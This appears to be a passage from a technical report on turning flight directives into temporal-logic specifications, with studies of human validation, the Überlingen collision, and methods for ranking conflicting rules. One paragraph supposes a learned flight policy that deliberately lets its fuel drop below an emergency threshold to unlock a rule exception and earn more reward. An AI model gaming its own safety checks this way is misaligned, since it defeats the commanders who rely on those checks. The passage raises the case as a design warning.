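The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between participants. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant. The scoring was harsh in that it counted rejecting a bad specification for the wrong reason as an error, although a commander would only need the rejection.

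Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. Participants liked the English text best but were no more accurate with it. The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, though all had only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were much shorter than those in any real system.

### Approving bad specifications

Participants did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, which was the most important case to catch, they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented case, the obvious plan wins, so someone who searched this way would approve the specification.

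Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so a commander would learn little by asking an expert "are you sure?" Participants were more confident when they were right, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

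Siu and colleagues looked for the same bias in data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had all encountered LTL. Some questions asked whether a trace satisfied a formula, so there were only two possible answers. Participants scored higher than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they were better at recognising traces that satisfied the formula than traces that violated it. In one group, right answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones on the violating traces. That group appears to be the 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud, so the lack of significance is weak evidence, though the result is in the same direction as the bias.

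The researchers also searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can readily understand temporal logic, and found 25. Three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors. The search used one database and one query, so it may have missed some tests.

### Asking people to construct example flights

If people approve a formula after finding one good plan, a natural remedy is to make them search harder. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 adults in *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title by a team that included Siu. In this simpler game, Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

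The researchers assigned 51 participants to three groups. Another four participants thought aloud, and the researchers analysed their results separately. The control group only judged whether the specifications were valid. The other two groups also had to draw plans on the map that satisfied the specification, either three winning plans to answer "valid" or one losing plan to answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that violated the specification.

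| Group | People | Gave up | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drawing plans, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drawing plans, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

The times and accuracy figures leave out the people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Because the groups were small, the feedback group's five-point lead over the control group is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement from one session of practice, but a smaller, useful improvement is still possible.

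The drawing task could also miss losing plans. If 10% of the plans that a specification allows are losing ones, three plans picked at random will all win 73% of the time. Participants weren't picking at random, since they were looking for winning plans. When the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to satisfy it, but missed the losing plans that it also allowed.

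The plans also showed how well people check traces against a specification. Without feedback, 34% of the plans violated the specification they were meant to satisfy. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 plans, or 21%. Some plans missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole clauses. A software monitor doesn't make these errors, so software should do the trace checking, but validation is harder to hand over to software.

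### Comparing 45% with 65%

The higher score in the second experiment doesn't show that people had improved. The 2023 experiment offered three answers, so random guessing would score 33%, while the 2024 experiment offered two, so guessing would score 50%. Participants beat guessing by 12 percentage points in 2023 and by 15 in 2024. The 2024 specifications were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, which would tend to lower scores, but the analysis excluded people who gave up, which would tend to raise them.

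The approval bias did not reappear clearly in the 2024 study, where accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid. Drawing plans, or having only one way to say "invalid", may have reduced the bias. The 2024 study also had less power to detect it, with about 430 analysed answers compared with 1,860 in the earlier study.

Suppose that a translator gets 88 formulas in 100 right, about the rate of the best aerospace tool in the previous section, and that a reviewer is right 65% of the time on good and bad formulas alike. The reviewer approves 57 of the 88 good formulas and 4 of the 12 bad ones. Bad formulas make up 7% of those approved, down from 12% before review. But the reviewer rejects 31 good formulas, so four rejections in five are mistakes. A reviewer biased toward approval would reject fewer good formulas but approve more bad ones.

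### Would pilots do better?

Hurley and colleagues write that people who know the task would make more useful participants than complete novices. Pilots work with precise procedures, in which the difference between "until" and "unless" can matter. They also know many ways a flight can go wrong. One volunteer imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, checked whether the rules prevented it, and then checked whether the robot could miss its goal. A pilot who read φ with the same suspicion would soon find the dive after H. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are trained to find such cases.

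Knowledge of flying could also do harm. Siu and colleagues review experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in Z, another formal specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, participants reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. Consider the alert rule

`G (alert → F[0, 30 s] (h ≥ 3000))`

Suppose a formula requires the aircraft to eventually reach 3,000 feet. A pilot may read it as "climb back to 3,000 feet and stay there", because a pilot would do that. But a policy that touches 3,000 feet for one second and then descends also satisfies the formula. Procedures for human crews omit many details because crews fill them in from experience, and a pilot may do the same when reading the formula.

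A short course is unlikely to fix this. In Vinter's studies, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Long experience does seem to produce consistent judgements. Fang and colleagues asked ten graduate students and researchers, each with at least three years of STL experience, to judge whether formulas were correct. Their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. But experts can agree and still be wrong if they all overlook the same loophole. Also, few squadrons have anyone with three years of STL experience.

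Pilots would also have little time to check a specification in the air. The control group in the 2024 experiment took up to two minutes for each one. That would use up to 40% of the directive's five-minute limit for a judgement that was right 62% of the time. Stress may make checking harder. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, directed a group of robots through a language model and temporal logic. Their heart rate and skin response rose when something went wrong and they had to find an alternative, which is also when a commander is likely to issue a new directive.

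### Questions that a solver can answer

Neither capture-the-flag experiment gave participants a satisfiability check, which determines whether any trace satisfies a formula. For LTL, software can build an automaton from the formula and search for an accepting path. If there is none, the formula contradicts itself. Running the same check on the formula's negation shows whether the rule forbids anything. Both checks are automatic but catch only gross errors. φ passes both, and so does `¬inR`, the formula for "never enter area R" with the "always" operator missing.

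A more useful check adds a question to the formula. To find out whether φ allows flights below 500 feet, software can test whether

`φ ∧ F (h < 500)`

has a solution. It does, and the solver can return one, such as the dive after H. A pilot could ask the question in ordinary words, and an interface could turn it into a formula. The solver needs a map and a model of the aircraft, or it may return flights that jump from one place to another. It also answers only the questions that someone thinks to ask.

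Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that software could, in principle, have answered every question in both experiments, because winning was easy to define. They needed a task with an objectively right answer, and they argue that people who can't validate such a simple intent will do worse with harder ones. In flying, the human check matters most for requirements that nobody has written down.

### Showing what the formula allows

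Software can also produce example flights without a question. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool called STL Debugger, which takes a formula and generates a signal that satisfies it. The user compares the signal with what they meant and revises the formula. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous driving situations and found that it helped even people with a background in logic, though they based this on their own experience, not a measured comparison.

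The drawing experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters. A typical flight that satisfies φ looks fine. Hurley and colleagues propose generating a varied set of flights that barely satisfy the formula, meaning those with the smallest robustness. For φ, one might come within 0.99 nautical miles of H at second 299 and fly straight on, which would show a commander that the formula doesn't require holding there. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating simulated robots, already uses robustness scores to pick which of hundreds of test runs are worth viewing.

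Searching for flights with low robustness won't find every loophole, however. Suppose an aircraft stays at 4,000 feet until it is 5 nautical miles past the ridge, then turns back and descends to 500 feet on the near side. It still satisfies the altitude clause by a wide margin, so the search would miss it, although it is probably the flight the commander would most want to see. The examples therefore have to include different kinds of flight as well as different margins.

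Another approach is to describe the formula instead of the flights. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends checking machine-written formulas with ltl2timeline, a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline for non-expert developers. A clearer display may help, but the volunteers in 2023 were no more accurate with the format they preferred.

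In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), participants checked candidate STL formulas by reading a description of what each one means. They either accepted the formula or wrote a correction in English, which the software used in its next attempt. With the four larger translation models, participants accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. With a very small model, they accepted one in only 3 of 40 sessions and wrote 297 corrections. So people don't approve everything, at least when a translation is bad enough. But the participants themselves judged whether a formula was correct, so a high acceptance rate doesn't rule out subtler faults that they missed.

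### Choosing between rival formulas

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is, to counter the tendency to approve. Software can go further and hide the formulas. NEUROSTAR, the translator in the previous section, already searches for traces on which its candidates disagree and has a language model judge them. A pilot could do the judging instead, by saying whether such a flight would be acceptable. For the running directive, the flights could be these:

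| Rival formulas | A flight on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| `high U past` or `high W past` | Stays high, but turns for home before the ridge |
| `high W past` or `G (high ∨ past)` | Crosses the ridge, comes back and descends to 2,500 feet |
| `F[0, 300 s] atH` or `F[0, 300 s] G[0, 120 s] atH` | Passes over H at second 280 and keeps going |
| `G ¬inR ∧ (high W past)` or `(¬inR ∧ high) W past` | Enters area R after crossing the ridge |

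A pilot who answered such questions would be judging flights, which pilots know, without reading any logic.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a method that learns a specification by asking the user about example traces. The software lists every LTL formula up to a certain size that fits the traces labelled so far. It picks two of these candidates, generates a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user to accept or reject it. Each answer eliminates all the candidates that conflict with it. In the paper's example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. One candidate requires only that a delivery eventually follow each pickup, and the user rules it out by rejecting the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver".

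The method provably finds the right formula if the list of candidates contains it and the software compares all the rivals. In tests on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, it needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond ten initial labelled traces. The average was 2.5 when it showed only traces that were possible in a given environment. For an aircraft, a simulator could identify the possible traces.

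The user in all these tests was a program that always labelled traces correctly. Pilots would sometimes make mistakes, and a wrong label permanently eliminates the right formula unless the software lets them change an answer. Someone who labels each flight correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets 16 in a row right only 44% of the time. Asking about the same difference twice, with different flights, would catch some errors but require more questions. Roy and Huang mention earlier work by Gavran and others that also asked users to judge behaviours on which candidate formulas disagreed, but started from a smaller set of formulas that might leave out the right one.

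Every candidate specification also uses the same propositions. If `high` means 3,000 feet above sea level and the commander meant 3,000 feet above the ground, all the candidates are wrong, and no flight will expose the error by satisfying one and violating another. A pilot might notice the error if a display drew each flight over the terrain, with area R and holding point H marked.

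## What happens when rules conflict or must be broken?

Rules that are each sensible on their own can conflict in flight. On the night of 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller instructed a crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The crew descended and hit another aircraft, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

### The collision at Überlingen

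The Tupolev passenger jet and the Boeing 757 freighter both carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of controllers. When a collision looks imminent, TCAS issues each crew a resolution advisory, telling one to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German bureau that investigates aircraft accidents.

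| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend from 36,000 to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the command to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
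| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending when they met. The BFU's list of causes includes the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev's descent against its advisory, and contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but its wording gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Neither the operator's regulations nor the ICAO documents clearly stated what a crew should do if the controller and TCAS disagreed. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the advisory whatever the controller instructs, unless doing so is too dangerous.

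### How a formula states which rule takes precedence

Two formulas from the air traffic control monitor described earlier reproduce the clash:

- `G (readback → F≤δ descending)`: an aircraft is descending within δ seconds of its pilot's readback of a descent.
- `G (climbRA → ¬F≤δ descending)`: an aircraft does not descend within δ seconds of any moment at which an advisory to climb is active.

If a pilot reads back a descent while an advisory to climb is active, no flight can satisfy both formulas, because the first requires a descent within δ seconds and the second forbids one. The remedy is to write an exception into the rule that gives way:

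`G (readback → F≤δ (descending ∨ climbRA))`

Putting the exception in the other formula would be just as easy and would give the controller priority, so a person has to choose. As written, the exception also cancels the controller's instruction permanently. Both operators' manuals told crews to return to their assigned level after the conflict, so the formula needs another clause to restore the instruction.

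Luvini and colleagues also include a rule that the controller must not issue an immediate descent instruction while an advisory is active. When they replayed the accident, their monitor reported at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision, that the Tupolev was descending against its advisory and had not responded within the permitted five seconds. Two seconds later, it flagged the controller's repeated instruction.

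The timing is encouraging, but the replay used a trace reconstructed from the accident report, including the advisories in both cockpits. A monitor in the control room that night would not have had those advisories, because the aircraft did not transmit them to the ground. The formulas also follow ICAO procedures from 2016, which settle a question of priority that the 2002 documents left unclear. And the monitor's first alert came two seconds after a pilot in the Tupolev had pointed out the command to climb, so the crew already had the information but still needed a rule for ranking it.

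### Room for emergencies

US law now ranks these two commands. Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, section 91.123 of title 14, forbids a pilot to deviate from a controller's clearance without an amended clearance, an emergency or a TCAS advisory. As a formula, this is

`G (deviating → (amended ∨ emergency ∨ advisory))`

The next paragraph of the same section forbids flying contrary to a controller's instruction "except in an emergency" and doesn't mention advisories. A literal translation, `G (contrary → emergency)`, would flag a pilot who follows an advisory to climb when the controller has said to descend. A lawyer would read the paragraphs together, since a third one requires pilots to notify the controller if they deviate from an instruction because of an advisory. Translating the section one sentence at a time would create an unintended conflict.

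The broadest exception is in section 91.3, Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Section 107.21, Code of Federal Regulations' *In-flight emergency*, gives the remote pilot of a small drone the same authority over the drone rules. For the running directive, the simplest translation is

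`((h ≥ 3000) ∨ emergency) W (x ≥ 0)`

This formula needs a detector for `emergency`. If the detector is a button, a person makes the judgement, but a remote pilot who has lost the link cannot use it. If the detector is a program, the learned policy may be able to affect it. Suppose the engineer defines an emergency as less than 20 minutes of fuel. A policy that gets more reward for taking the low gap through the ridge could then learn to wait until its fuel falls below that limit.

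The formula also doesn't capture "to the extent required". If an aircraft has to descend to 2,700 feet to get out of icing, the formula also permits a descent to 500 feet. The engineer could add a second floor for emergencies, for example `(h ≥ 3000 ∨ (emergency ∧ h ≥ 2500))`, but that fixes the extent before anyone knows what the emergency is. Applying the legal phrase means comparing what the pilot did with what would have been enough. A temporal formula is evaluated on one flight at a time, so it can't make that comparison.

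### Told to stay above 3,000 feet and below 2,800

A learned policy has no such judgement to fall back on when its rules contradict each other. Suppose that a commander sets a floor of 3,000 feet, someone else adds a ceiling of 2,800, and the specification becomes

`G (h ≥ 3000) ∧ G (h ≤ 2800)`

The robustness of the combined floor and ceiling rules is the smaller of h − 3,000 and 2,800 − h, where h is the altitude. No altitude makes this positive, but some altitudes score better than others. The table compares plain robustness with two scores that weight the floor three times as heavily as the ceiling. The weighted minimum multiplies each margin by its weight and takes the smaller result. The weighted sum adds up the weighted violations.

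| Altitude | Below the floor by | Above the ceiling by | Robustness | Weighted minimum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 200 | 0 | −200 | −600 | −600 |
| 2,900 | 100 | 100 | **−100** | −300 | −400 |
| 2,950 | 50 | 150 | −150 | **−150** | −300 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 200 | −200 | −200 | **−200** |

If one rule sets a floor of 3,000 feet and another sets a ceiling of 2,800, a policy that maximises robustness flies at 2,900 feet and breaks both rules by 100 feet. If the floor keeps the aircraft off a ridge and the ceiling keeps it below other traffic, a pilot would follow one rule and report breaking the other. The compromise is sensible only if both limits include a buffer. If each buffer is 150 feet, 2,900 feet is safe, but 3,000 feet is not because it exceeds the ceiling by 200 feet.

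Other training methods do no better. The arithmetic-geometric mean, one of the smoothed measures described earlier, scores −100 at every altitude from 2,800 to 3,000 feet, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer any of them. If the automaton encodes that the two limits exclude each other, every flight fails at its first entry and earns the same reward. The whole-formula filter by So and colleagues replaces a bad action with the one that has the highest achievable robustness, so it would steer any policy towards 2,900 feet. But its guarantee assumes that the aircraft can satisfy the specification at the start. Logic-VLA's tests don't help here, because its developers assumed that the formula never conflicts with the instruction.

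### Weighted STL and ranked rules

Weighted versions of STL let an engineer mark some parts of a formula as more important than others. As the table shows, the effect depends on how the score combines the weights. With a weighted minimum, the best altitude moves from 2,900 to 2,950 feet at a ratio of 3 to 1 and to 2,980 feet at 9 to 1, but no finite ratio brings it to 3,000. A weighted sum moves it to 3,000 feet as soon as the floor has the larger weight.

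In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) object to weighting rules because the weights depend heavily on the situation, are easy to misinterpret and often require putting all margins on a common scale. They also reject writing every exception in advance, because the rules that might conflict often form too many combinations to list (twenty rules make 190 pairs).

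Another option is a rulebook, which *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines as a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a violation score, such as how many metres a car strays into the left lane. One rule can outrank another. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding a collision outranks using the turn signals correctly. Two rules can also be equal or incomparable, and if they are incomparable, the ranking leaves the choice between them open.

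Leaving some rules unranked against each other lets a rulebook reflect real disagreement, but then there may be no single best trajectory. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this by grouping rules into classes and ranking every class. It proposes deriving the ranking from empirical studies or local data. Software then compares two trajectories on the highest-priority rules they violate and moves down the ranking only if they tie. If the altitude floor ranks above the ceiling, the aircraft flies at 3,000 feet. If the floor and the ban on area R rank above the deadline, an aircraft that could reach H on time only by flying low arrives late.

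Solvers usually minimise a single number, so Halder and colleagues convert a strict ranking of rules into one. They round each violation to a limited number of levels and give the most important rule the leading digits. They use binary digits, but the idea is the same in decimal. For example, if violations are measured in steps of 10 feet, rounded down, the solver could minimise 100 times the floor violation plus the ceiling violation.

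| Altitude | Steps below the floor | Steps above the ceiling | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 2,990 | 1 | 19 | 119 |
| 2,991 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The solver would choose 2,991 feet, because a violation 9 feet below the floor rounds down to zero. The rounding steps therefore have to be smaller than any violation the commander would mind.

Halder and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a car that has to pass a broken-down vehicle. Their ranking rejects the trajectory that collides, then those that pass the vehicle but never return to the lane, and keeps the one that leaves the lane and comes back. They also propose a violation measure that combines size with duration, so that a one-second dip below a limit counts less than a minute below it.

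A strict ranking ignores how badly each rule is broken. If the altitude floor outranks the ban on area R, the aircraft will fly five miles through R to avoid being one step below the floor. Putting both rules in the same class would prevent this, but someone would then have to decide how many feet below the floor count as much as a mile inside R, which reintroduces weights.

### Minimum-violation planning

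Minimum-violation planning searches for the flight that breaks the rules least. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) starts from an ordered list of LTL formulas because robots often can't satisfy a whole mission. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from driving, where one Singapore handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road, a driver can't pass the car without breaking one of these rules.

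*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a way to plan when the goal can't be reached without breaking a rule. It builds an automaton from the ranked safety rules and assigns penalties to violations, which determine how unsafe each trajectory is. The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories, tracks the automaton's state along each branch, and keeps the least unsafe trajectory that reaches the goal. If several are equally unsafe, it picks the one that scores best on a second measure, such as length.

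This order puts the goal above every safety rule. That suits a car stuck behind a parked one, but if the only way to H led through area R, the planner would send the aircraft through R by the least unsafe route. A commander might prefer that the aircraft not reach H, and moving "reach H" into the ranked list, below the ban on entering R, would allow that.

### Detecting, repairing and explaining an impossible directive

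Ranking rules makes sense once a conflict is unavoidable, but software can detect some conflicts before the flight. A satisfiability check immediately finds that the STL formula with the two altitudes has no solution. An LTL version could pass the same check because the solver treats `above` and `below` as unrelated propositions. `G above ∧ G below` is therefore consistent unless another formula states that `above` and `below` can't both be true.

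Other directives are consistent but impossible for a given aircraft. Suppose H is 12 nautical miles away and the aircraft flies at 120 knots. It needs 330 seconds to get within 1 nautical mile of H, so it can't meet the five-minute limit. Detecting this requires a model of the aircraft and the wind as well as the formula.

Once software has detected a conflict, repair means replacing the specification with a similar one that the aircraft can satisfy. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* cites earlier work of this kind. For the deadline, a repair could extend the limit to 330 seconds or relax "within 1 nautical mile" to 2 nautical miles. A pilot who replied "unable, five and a half minutes" would be making the first of these repairs.

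The result depends on how the software measures closeness. If it minimises the largest change to any limit, it moves the floor and the ceiling by 100 feet each, and the aircraft is back at 2,900 feet. If it changes as few clauses as possible, it moves only one limit, by 200 feet, but the measure doesn't determine which one. The repair method therefore implies a priority among the rules even if nobody has stated one.

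Software can explain a conflict and leave the commander to decide which rule to relax. For a contradictory formula, it can remove one clause at a time and test whether the rest is satisfiable. Suppose the directive contains the floor, the ceiling, the deadline and the ban on R. Removing the floor or the ceiling makes it satisfiable, but removing the deadline or the ban doesn't, so the explanation is that the floor conflicts with the ceiling.

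Synthesis needs a different explanation when no controller exists. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe synthesis as returning either a controller or evidence that there is none. That evidence is a winning strategy for the environment in its game against the aircraft, meaning a way to force the aircraft to break a rule. In the earlier mission to photograph area R, range control can do this by activating the area once the aircraft is inside. A commander who sees that sequence can ask range control for advance warning.

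The approaches also differ in who decides and when the pilot finds out:

| Approach | Who sets the priorities | When the pilot learns of the conflict | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | The engineer who picks the weights | Perhaps only from the aircraft's behaviour | Learned policies in simulation, through weighted rewards |
| Rulebooks | Engineers, from law, studies or local data | When the plan appears, if the display shows the broken rule | Planning and control for cars |
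| Minimum-violation planning | Whoever orders the rules, and the planner's designer if the goal always wins | As for rulebooks | Planning for cars |
| Repair | The designer of the closeness measure, or a person who approves the change | Before the flight, if someone has to approve it | A shield around a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Explanation | The commander, after reading it | Before the flight | Controller synthesis |

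The car studies compute trajectories with planners and solvers, not learned policies, and a car can stop while someone decides what to do. The repair entry is the GR(1) method from the section on shields. It rewrites its specification after an assumption fails, so a pilot would learn of the change during the flight at best. The closest work on aircraft is the drone planner mentioned earlier, which selectively relaxes its task objectives. These results therefore don't establish how a learned flight policy would behave when rules conflict.

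### Refusing or complying in part

Refusing an impossible directive is easiest to justify before the aircraft has started to follow it. A contradiction often means somebody has made a mistake, such as a misheard number or an altitude above the ground where the commander meant above sea level. Following half of the directive would hide the mistake. In the US, section 91.123 already requires pilots who are uncertain about a clearance to request clarification immediately. Refusal also keeps two aircraft from resolving the same conflict in different ways, as happened at Überlingen, where one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

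An aircraft in flight can't refuse, however, because it is always doing something. If the Tupolev's crew had rejected both commands and stayed level while they asked for clarification, they would have had 36 seconds to get an answer. Whatever an aircraft does while it waits is a choice between the rules, so someone has to choose its default behavior in advance.

Partial compliance also matters after a directive has become impossible to satisfy in full. Suppose a headwind makes the aircraft five seconds late at H, but the commander still wants it to stay out of area R. A policy trained with a single pass-or-fail reward receives no further penalty for entering R, because the automaton has already moved to `failed`. Training with a separate penalty for each clause would keep the remaining rules in force, although the designer would then have to weight or rank the penalties.

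The system can reasonably refuse, explain and offer a repair when there is time to talk, and otherwise follow a short ranking of rules that everyone knows in advance. The BFU's recommendation on advisories is such a ranking, with one exception for danger.

The aircraft would also have to report which rule it had dropped. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency had been busy, and the controller did not notice the message. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. A learned policy could have a similar duty, such as `G (dropped → F[0, 2 s] reported)`, which an onboard monitor could check.
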